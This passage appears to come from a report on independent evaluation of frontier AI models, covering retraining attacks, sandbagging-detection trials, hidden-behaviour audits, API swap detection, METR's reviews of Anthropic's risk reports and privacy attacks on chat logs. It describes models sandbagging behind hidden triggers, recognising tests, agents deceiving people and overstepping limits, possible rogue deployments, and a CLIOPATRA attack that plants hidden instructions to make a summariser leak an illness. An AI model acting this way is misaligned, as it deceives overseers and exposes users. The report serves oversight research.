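Testers limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked, because their best attack raised the score by only two percentage points. Tampering raised it by 40 points, almost to the level of the original model. The method in the last row resisted the attacks best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

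Retraining was the most effective kind of tampering. The better of two retraining attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then tried its own prompt attacks, which it had kept secret from the researchers outside the institute. Retraining matched or beat those on 60 of the 65 models. The retraining attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 rounds of adjustment. For six of the eight removal methods, a single round could raise the score by more than 25 points.

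Retraining probably uncovered biology the models already knew instead of teaching them new biology, because their scores rose towards the original model's 70% and stopped there, after very little training.

Retraining can still overstate the present danger from a model that people can reach only through a company's interface. For the model treated with representation rerouting, 28% is the best estimate of what users could get with known prompt attacks, and 66% is a cautious estimate of what they might get with attacks nobody has invented yet. If the weights leak, or the company lets customers retrain the model, 66% becomes the realistic figure. All these models were made from one small model, so larger ones may behave differently. Helping someone make a weapon also takes much more than passing a multiple-choice test.

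### A blind test for sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tested whether evaluators could detect a model that was deliberately underperforming. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a hidden trigger. For one of these, called Oak, the trigger was a two-space indent in the text describing its tools. Oak did well on a hacking test with that indent and badly with the usual four spaces. The other three models did not deliberately underperform, but two of them had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives or suddenly switching into Greek.

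A second team had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how many there were. It spent 160 person-hours on the models without retraining them and judged one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and would have deployed only Cedar, a sandbagger trained to copy the mistakes of a weaker model. The team had some white-box access at this stage and used probes, which are simple tools for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers but also gave false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

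The team then had another 80 person-hours, with permission to retrain the models on up to 16 correct answers, and got two of the five right. Retraining Cedar on a single correct answer restored its full performance. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test, though later analysis showed that it would have worked. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved with retraining too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

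Those false alarms matter much less for measuring how dangerous a model could be than for judging whether it is deceiving its testers, because testers can use the score after retraining whatever the reason for the lower one. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retrain models on examples of the test task to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. The study used only one team of testers and ten models, five of them from an easier practice round, so it can't provide reliable detection rates. Retraining may also restore full performance more easily in a model with a built-in trigger than in one that sandbags on its own.

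### When internal access didn't help

Access to a model's internal activity was less useful in a larger experiment. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny them when asked. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

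The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many different fragments of text, which the model under examination continued outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models but added little or nothing elsewhere. One white-box tool, which adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

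This result doesn't contradict the one on hazardous biology. Sheshadri and colleagues were looking for hidden habits, not suppressed knowledge, and their white-box tools read or adjusted the models' internal activity without retraining them. Their investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also a fairly small model and often failed to use good evidence that its tools had found. The most successful "black-box" tools depend on making a model continue raw text or on writing the start of its reply, which most public chat products don't allow.

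The experiments make a good case for AL2, because retraining on a few examples uncovered much that prompting had not. The case for AL3 will remain weaker until testers can better interpret what they see inside a model.

### Testing a product that is already public

Anyone can test a chatbot after its release, but as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) explains, outside auditors usually see only a fixed interface and can't inspect the company's records or control how the model selects each word. They may not know the model's version, its hidden instructions or which filters are on. Query limits can also keep their samples too small to support a conclusion.

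The system can also change during a test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from 2025. The version of Grok on the social network X ran three times with altered hidden instructions, because of rogue employees or a faulty update. At Anthropic, technical faults worsened Claude's answers for weeks before the company noticed. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A safety test in those weeks would partly have measured the faults.

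Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints to find out how common unannounced changes are. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first words of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each day's averages with the previous day's and counted only exceptionally large jumps. In tests on their own models, the underlying method could detect a single step of retraining.

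Researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three involved models with public weights, which companies other than the developer often host, and none were at the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly. The average rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, which implies about a 6% chance that a given endpoint will change during a four-week test.

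This method needs word probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, would provide. The 2026 study needs only the words themselves. It uses prompts for which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first words. If the model's internal scores for the words are *z*₁ and *z*₂, their probabilities have the ratio

*p*₁/*p*₂ = e^((*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*),

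where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice. Suppose the scores start out equal and a small change to the model moves them apart by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the first word's probability rises from 50% to 51%, which would take thousands of queries to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to more than 99%, and a few queries are enough.

With this method, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight of them (15%). One provider's public log confirmed one of these changes, showing that the provider had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice its size. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year. Most of the endpoints tested were cheap services from smaller providers, so the 15% probably says little about ChatGPT or Claude.

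Neither method reveals what has changed. Both would probably miss a new filter that acts only on questions about weapons, because their short, harmless prompts would never trigger it. A provider could also learn to recognise the monitoring prompts and keep returning the old answers to them.

### Detecting a swapped model

A provider might also save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model than the one it advertises. A safety tester would then get a mixture of two models' answers and attribute them all to one. Swaps are hard to detect because honest providers run the same model with different settings. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that checks based on a model's text can therefore wrongly flag an honest provider. Its proposed method identifies a model by the tools it chooses, and detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

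Testers can partly distinguish model swaps from honest changes using text alone. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method for estimating what share of a service's answers come from another model. After a moderate change of temperature, the estimate was 4%, when the correct share was zero. After a complete swap, it was 53%, which is far below the correct 100% but easy to distinguish from 4%.

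*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with the harder case in which a provider uses another model for only some of the answers. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely it would be to give each of the service's answers. A legitimate change of settings shifts these scores together, so the auditor finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch and corrects for it. Answers from another model tend to remain unlikely after the correction. The auditor counts the answers that are still unlikely and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate settings would produce.

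The researchers tried this with 200 requests, of which a cheaper model answered 10%. The method detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. False alarms stayed below 7% at all 26 endpoints that served only the advertised model. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, run on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, the method never detected a 10% swap and detected a 25% swap only 7% of the time. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

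Someone testing a closed product can check for changes by sending the same set of prompts at the start, during the test and at the end, including some that the filters should catch. If the answers shift, they can analyse the results from before and after the shift separately. It would be simpler for the developer to keep one version available throughout the test and state in writing which one it is.

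### What European rules mean by "appropriate" access

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". The Code defines best practice as what model providers generally accept, and the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, but it doesn't specify which kinds of access belong to each. It does say that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

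Charnock and colleagues believe that the three standards correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though they admit that the Code is open to other readings. They have a good argument for including versions without safeguards in the minimum. The Code already requires companies to give such versions, with their chains of thought, to outside evaluators who monitor a model after its release, and it would be strange for evaluators who examine the model before release to receive less. But if a standard is based on accepted practice, companies can keep it low by all granting little access.

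The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, can also evaluate a model itself without relying on the Code. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this if a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate large-scale risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. If a company fails to give access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how much access the Office would insist on.

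### The companies' case for limits

The companies make their case in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They want outside assessors to receive only the information needed for their work, and to prove that they can handle sensitive material before they get any. The companies particularly want to protect training data and model weights. According to the report, few organisations are qualified to do assessments, and thorough testing takes a lot of time and computing power.

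Deeper access carries real security risks, as people who favour it accept. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and that a record of successful attacks on a filter would be useful to criminals. An evaluator who works for several companies might also carry one firm's know-how to another. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, warn that remote testing gives hostile states and other attackers a chance to steal a model or tamper with it.

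The evaluators mainly answer that testers can use a model without having a copy of it. Testers can send their training examples to the company, which retrains the model on its own servers and lets them query the retrained model. The company can record everything they do and close their accounts on an agreed date. Testers can also work at the company's offices, or use sealed computing to run tests on material they can't see. Standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce the work for the company's staff.

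Brundage and colleagues add that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their networks. But they propose four levels of assurance for audits and consider the top two not yet feasible, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test AI models and the Forum's members are the companies that would have to give outsiders access.

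The most important disagreement is over versions without refusal training. For assessors who bring their own methods, the Forum says that a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough, and that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". Charnock and colleagues consider such a version part of the minimum. The Forum's own report supports their position, saying that safety training often makes only shallow changes and leaves harmful abilities accessible. It also lists treating the absence of evidence as evidence of absence as a common error in safety arguments, and a tester who sees only refusals has little more than an absence of evidence. The companies have a stronger case for withholding the weights and the raw training data, because a tester without them can still learn a great deal about a model's abilities, provided the company is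 willing to run the retraining.

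## Risk reports: whether a developer's safety claims can be checked from documents

A company's risk report is a written argument that its AI models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Outsiders who read one closely can find missing evidence, contradictions and conclusions that don't follow, but they usually can't tell whether the reported facts are true or complete. The fullest record of such reviews comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which reviewed Anthropic's reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. By the last review, METR had seen far more of Anthropic's internal data than at the start, but Anthropic wouldn't let it publish most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

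| METR's review | Claim under review | What METR had beyond the public report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose very little risk of sabotage | Unredacted report, internal critique, sample test data, answers from staff | Agreed |
| March 2026 | So does Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed, with two major objections |
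| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 poses very little risk through automating research | Further non-public material | The report doesn't adequately support the claim |
| October 2026 | Newer models pose a low risk through misbehaviour in high-stakes settings | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Agreed, but questioned the methods |
| November 2026 | Newer models pose a low risk through automating research | Eleven weeks with internal data, about 15 interviews | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

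### The first review

Anthropic's first report was about sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, it might plant hidden flaws in software or corrupt the training data of future models. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen with Opus 4 and gave three general reasons for thinking the risk was very low: Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks longer than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

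For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the full report and the public version, so METR could confirm that Anthropic had marked every cut and that the cuts were fairly small. The only cuts that mattered to METR's conclusions were about how much more computing power Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that these details should stay secret but recommended a summary, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

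METR agreed with Anthropic about all nine routes and objected mostly to Anthropic's inferences. Anthropic noted that people could easily trick Opus 4 with malicious instructions, and took this as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complicated plans. METR thought this was hardly evidence, since a model can be easy to trick and still very capable. Anthropic also cited trials in which auditors had found a fault that its researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR replied that the fault was broad and easy to trigger, so finding it showed little about whether the auditors would notice a rare or subtle one.

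Anyone could have made these objections from the public report, but METR could also make them before publication, when Anthropic could still respond. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report.

### A questionnaire and a corrected answer

Some of Anthropic's claims depended on facts that weren't in the report, so METR sent the company an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions to confirm or deny. OpenAI had answered the first such checklist, for GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), those answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. The Opus 4 checklist asked, among other things, whether the model had ever seemed to underperform on purpose during training, and whether Anthropic knew anything else essential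 that it hadn't shared. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which would allow anyone who knew an answer was wrong to object.

One assumption was that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model for writing about misbehaviour in its chain of thought. A model penalised for this may stop writing about misbehaviour but keep misbehaving, so the absence of such writing would be weak evidence that it behaves well. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

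METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the checklist answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and that one revealed no substantial inconsistencies. Such interviews are better at detecting lies than mistakes, because employees may share the company's mistakes. METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power. It also couldn't publish the checklist answers, so readers know what METR asked but not which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

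### Two objections to the report on Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic judged the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed but raised two major objections.

Anthropic had tested the model's behaviour mainly in artificial scenarios. METR thought that the model might recognise these as tests and behave better than usual, and that Anthropic hadn't examined this possibility in enough depth. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more.

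METR also objected that Anthropic had very little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic employees, which METR didn't think would reliably catch worrying new abilities. A new ability would probably show up first in the work of a few people. If 2% of staff had seen it, a survey of 20 employees chosen at random would miss all of them about two-thirds of the time. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

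METR added that it would have been less confident that the overall risk was low if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Some of its confidence also came from private correspondence. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power, and METR at first considered the information about this scan significantly incomplete. METR downgraded the problem to minor after Anthropic told it more, including that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks and that staff had reviewed those themselves. A reader with only Anthropic's report would have been right to keep the original objection.

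METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued in a separate report that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and noted that the argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR (2026) criticised the staff survey here too, for its size and framing. Anthropic's claim could still have been correct despite these weaknesses.

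Anthropic was revising both February reports while METR reviewed them, so METR wrote two versions of each review. One version of the sabotage review covers the report of 11 February, and the other covers a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March (METR, 2026). Anyone citing METR's agreement therefore has to check which version of the report it applies to.

### Which advice the companies took

Besides the summary of redacted details, METR recommended in October 2025 that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on the chain of thought, and Anthropic proposed steps to do this in future models. METR also suggested testing whether models could tell an evaluation from real use, and making more predictions about their performance in advance. Five months later, METR complained in its review of the Opus 4.6 report that there was too little analysis of whether the model recognised tests, and that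 there were too few predictions that later results could prove wrong. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) at least listed among its limitations that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

In a narrower review for OpenAI, METR judged the design of experiments but did not run them. The experiments were part of OpenAI's risk assessment for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. METR (2025) released a summary of its input. According to *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, the summary came out on 23 October 2025 and covers both METR's recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.

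Reviewers can judge a test's design well from documents, because they can see what the test would miss. If a company planned to test a downloadable model only with prompts, a reviewer could object that criminals would retrain it. Che and colleagues recovered hazardous biology knowledge from their models by retraining them. But if the company then added retraining to its tests, the reviewer couldn't tell from the plan whether staff did it competently or reported all the results.

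### More access and more redaction

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers its models as of 15 July. METR reviewed two sections of it on very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised them as doubting the method but agreeing that the risk was low. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Even an unused veto makes a favourable review less convincing, because readers can't know whether the company would have allowed an unfavourable one.

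For the section on automated research, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the warning threshold Anthropic had set itself as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point.

METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and counts of the code that staff and AI had produced. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main findings. METR found that since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true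 figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that July's models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". METR needed the internal data to dispute Anthropic's claim about the threshold. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at the public models can still argue that progress hasn't sped up, apart from one jump.

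Outsiders can't repeat METR's analysis. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate, reported by 80,000 Hours, that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. METR's terms allowed it to state that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

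Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster and increase the danger. This is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a second reviewer under the same confidentiality terms. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the power to request an external review of the August report but hadn't done so. He has also suggested that Congress subpoena METR's full report.

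A second opinion would be valuable because the evidence is ambiguous, and another expert with the same files might reach a different conclusion. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detail, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive.

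### Four companies in one report

Earlier in the year, METR had used a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very hard to find or shut down.

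Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's full chain of thought. Each also answered questions about what its models could do, how it used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company. It wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

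The public report begins by stating that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. METR itself decided what was important, and it admits that companies removed a number of interesting details that it didn't mention. Any company could also have withdrawn without the public finding out if it did so before approving any disclosures.

METR says that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the report does little to show which of the four is safest. METR doesn't take payment for its evaluations, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that AI companies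 give it access and tokens to run their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

### What METR tested and what the companies told it

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence behind each finding, which makes it possible to separate METR's own results from the companies' statements.

| Finding | What METR tested | What the companies told it |
|---|---|---|
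| Agents could do days or weeks of skilled software work if progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy | Benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges | How they used agents internally |
| Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits | Cheating in METR's own tasks | Incidents they had noticed, and how they trained the models |
| The best models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks | How models did on four benchmarks without it | How they had built the models, and that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible |

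The finding on software work is the best supported, because METR could watch the agents do it. In one benchmark, agents had to recreate a complex program without seeing its code, and they completed some tasks that would take a person weeks. But METR still relied on each company to identify its most capable model.

METR also saw agents cheat in its own tests. But it had to rely more on the companies when it reported that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. A company that doesn't look for such incidents will have none to report. In October 2025, METR had advised Anthropic to work harder to find and document incidents, so that it would be more convincing if it said it had found none. A reviewer could also search the records directly, as METR later did with agents' transcripts after an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

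The finding about written reasoning depends heavily on trusting the companies. METR considered it crucial that the models' design kept them from reasoning at length without writing it down. METR could partly check this by testing the models without written reasoning, but it couldn't tell from their output whether training had taught them to make their reasoning look better than it was. The companies said they hadn't done this intentionally, but they could have done it by accident, and Anthropic's first answer about Opus 4 had been wrong on a very similar point.

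### Mistakes that a careful reader would miss

In the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the model did significantly better than earlier models on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably worse. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

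In another case, Anthropic discovered a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, says the company then retroactively worsened its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. No one could have learned of the gap from Anthropic's documents before then, because the company didn't know about it. Someone who tested the classifiers directly, or compared their logs with the traffic they were supposed to cover, might have found it.

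A reviewer's criticism is therefore more dependable than its approval. METR's objection to the employee survey would still apply if every figure in Anthropic's report were correct, but its agreement that the risk was low depends on those figures being correct and on Anthropic having left out nothing important.

Reviewers can reduce this dependence by checking the few most important facts against the original records, but they first need to know which facts those are. In its 2025 review, METR suggested that Anthropic spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that its conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. With such a list, a reviewer could ask for the training records behind the answer about the chain of thought, or the individual replies to the staff survey, without verifying all 186 pages.

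## Training data and private chats: answering questions about data the evaluator cannot see

Companies are especially reluctant to hand over training data and users' private chats, but outside researchers have answered questions about both without reading them. Usually the researcher writes a question, the company runs it on its own servers, and staff check the answer before releasing it. This protects the data fairly well, but it doesn't show that the company searched all the data, or the right data. Sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs can show that the search ran correctly, but they don't show that the data were complete either.

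### Searching a training set remotely

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a trial of remote searching with the AI research group EleutherAI. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying private data, wanted to find out whether a language model's training data contained dangerous knowledge of biology. For safety, the evaluator searched for three fairly harmless stand-ins: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and RSV, a common respiratory virus.

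EleutherAI kept more than 200,000 documents on its own servers. Most were ordinary web pages, but the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) had contributed a non-public collection with a lot of material on the three organisms. The evaluator first received mock data, which had the same format as the real documents but invented contents. The evaluator used the mock data to write and test a search program, then submitted the program through OpenMined's software, PySyft. EleutherAI could ask for changes or approve the program to run on the real data. Its staff inspected the results and released a summary, but not the documents.

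The program looked for documents in which a search term was unusually prominent, and flagged about 60.

| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were correct | Share of the relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |

The false alarms in the middle column are a nuisance, but the missed documents are more serious because, as OpenMined notes, a large model can learn from just a few loosely related documents. Suppose a search has a 60% chance of finding each relevant document. If the training set contains one such document, there is a 40% chance that the search will find nothing. With three, the chance falls to about 6%, but only if the misses are independent. In this project they probably weren't, since many of the missed documents were about commercial products and laboratory reagents, and a search can miss a whole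 category of documents.

OpenMined could calculate these error rates because the team already knew which documents were dangerous. An evaluator in a real audit wouldn't know, and couldn't read the unflagged documents to find out. OpenMined therefore advises that, before submitting a search, evaluators measure how well it works on other data.

The project was a demonstration and didn't examine a commercial developer's training set. OpenMined says it cared more about the method than the result. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), OpenMined has also worked with the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online. A company could run a keyword search fairly cheaply over the trillions of words used to train a large model, though staff would still have to review the code and the results. OpenMined left for future work how to show an evaluator that the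 agreed search ran on the promised data.

### Why removing names is not enough

A company could delete the names from its users' chats and give researchers the rest. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how much a language model could still learn about the users from such chats. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. After removing messages in which people explicitly described themselves, they asked Llama 3.3, a model with public weights, to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket.

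| Trait | Llama's score | Score from always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity, and a perfect score is 1. Country was the easiest trait to infer, partly because Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese. When Llama correctly identified a user's country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of their history.

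Llama also made systematic mistakes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was male, and classified 165 of the 360 women as men. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and failed to identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. These errors matter to an evaluator who wants to know how a chatbot treats teenagers but has no record of users' ages, because a model that infers enough to threaten people's privacy can still be too inaccurate to sort a company's logs by age.

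AI agents that can search the web have identified people by name, not just inferred their country. In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about how they used AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to particular scientific works, and in some cases to a single person. Scientists may be unusually easy to identify because they describe research they have published. Across all 1,250 interviews, *AgentDoxx* (2026) reports 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counts 53, including some to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors, rather than one person. The released data don't include the interviewees' real identities, so nobody outside Anthropic can be sure how many of the matches are right.

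These were interviews about people's work, and the share could be higher or lower for ordinary chats. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, also identified users of the technology forum Hacker News from pseudonymous profiles. This would have taken a human investigator hours. A company that releases transcripts can't take them back when better search tools appear.

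### Asking questions about Claude's users

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a spring 2026 pilot of remote queries on real private chats. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations using Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. Claude answered the team's own questions about each conversation, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted. The researchers saw only the descriptions and sizes of the resulting groups of conversations.

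Each team first tried its questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that it could read. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final questions, and other staff checked every group description before releasing it. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic redacted or removed descriptions covering 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations in each study. The only descriptions it hid because of misuse were those of how users had got around Claude's safeguards. The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

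The Stanford team found that people gave Claude tasks with serious consequences in more than half of the conversations, but nobody could check this by reading the conversations. Claude answers every question, even when a conversation offers little evidence. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a fault in every one. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading groups with real Claude data. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that the questions were badly worded, but a subtler mistake could have gone unnoticed.

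Anthropic warns researchers not to use the groups to measure how often harm occurs. Its 2024 tests of the tool's accuracy covered only topics, whereas the Oxford study examined users' emotions and Claude's behaviour. METR, which studied how much time Claude saves programmers, had a better check because it could compare Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study.

The pilot left out business customers and was slow. Anthropic's own researchers refine a question over several weeks, but outsiders couldn't, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Anthropic recommends a classifier with fixed categories for estimating how common a behaviour is.

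### Leaks through group summaries

Group summaries are safer than transcripts, but they can still reveal private facts. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable text in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the summaries quoted examples from the conversations, they leaked planted text from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and automatically removed anything that looked like an identifier. This stopped the leaks but cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The test was easier than real life because the filter included patterns matching the planted text. It would miss a description that identifies someone without a name or number.

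The attack in *CLIOPATRA* is harder to stop. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's illness. The attacker writes a chat containing the known details so that the software will group it with the target's chat. The attacker's chat also contains hidden instructions telling the summarising model to reveal the illness. If a group needs at least 50 chats to be published, the attacker plants 49 copies, so the group appears only if the target's chat joins it.

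This method revealed the illness in up to 65% of synthetic medical chats on a private copy of Clio, and the answers it extracted were almost always right. The success rate fell when the researchers added more ordinary chats.

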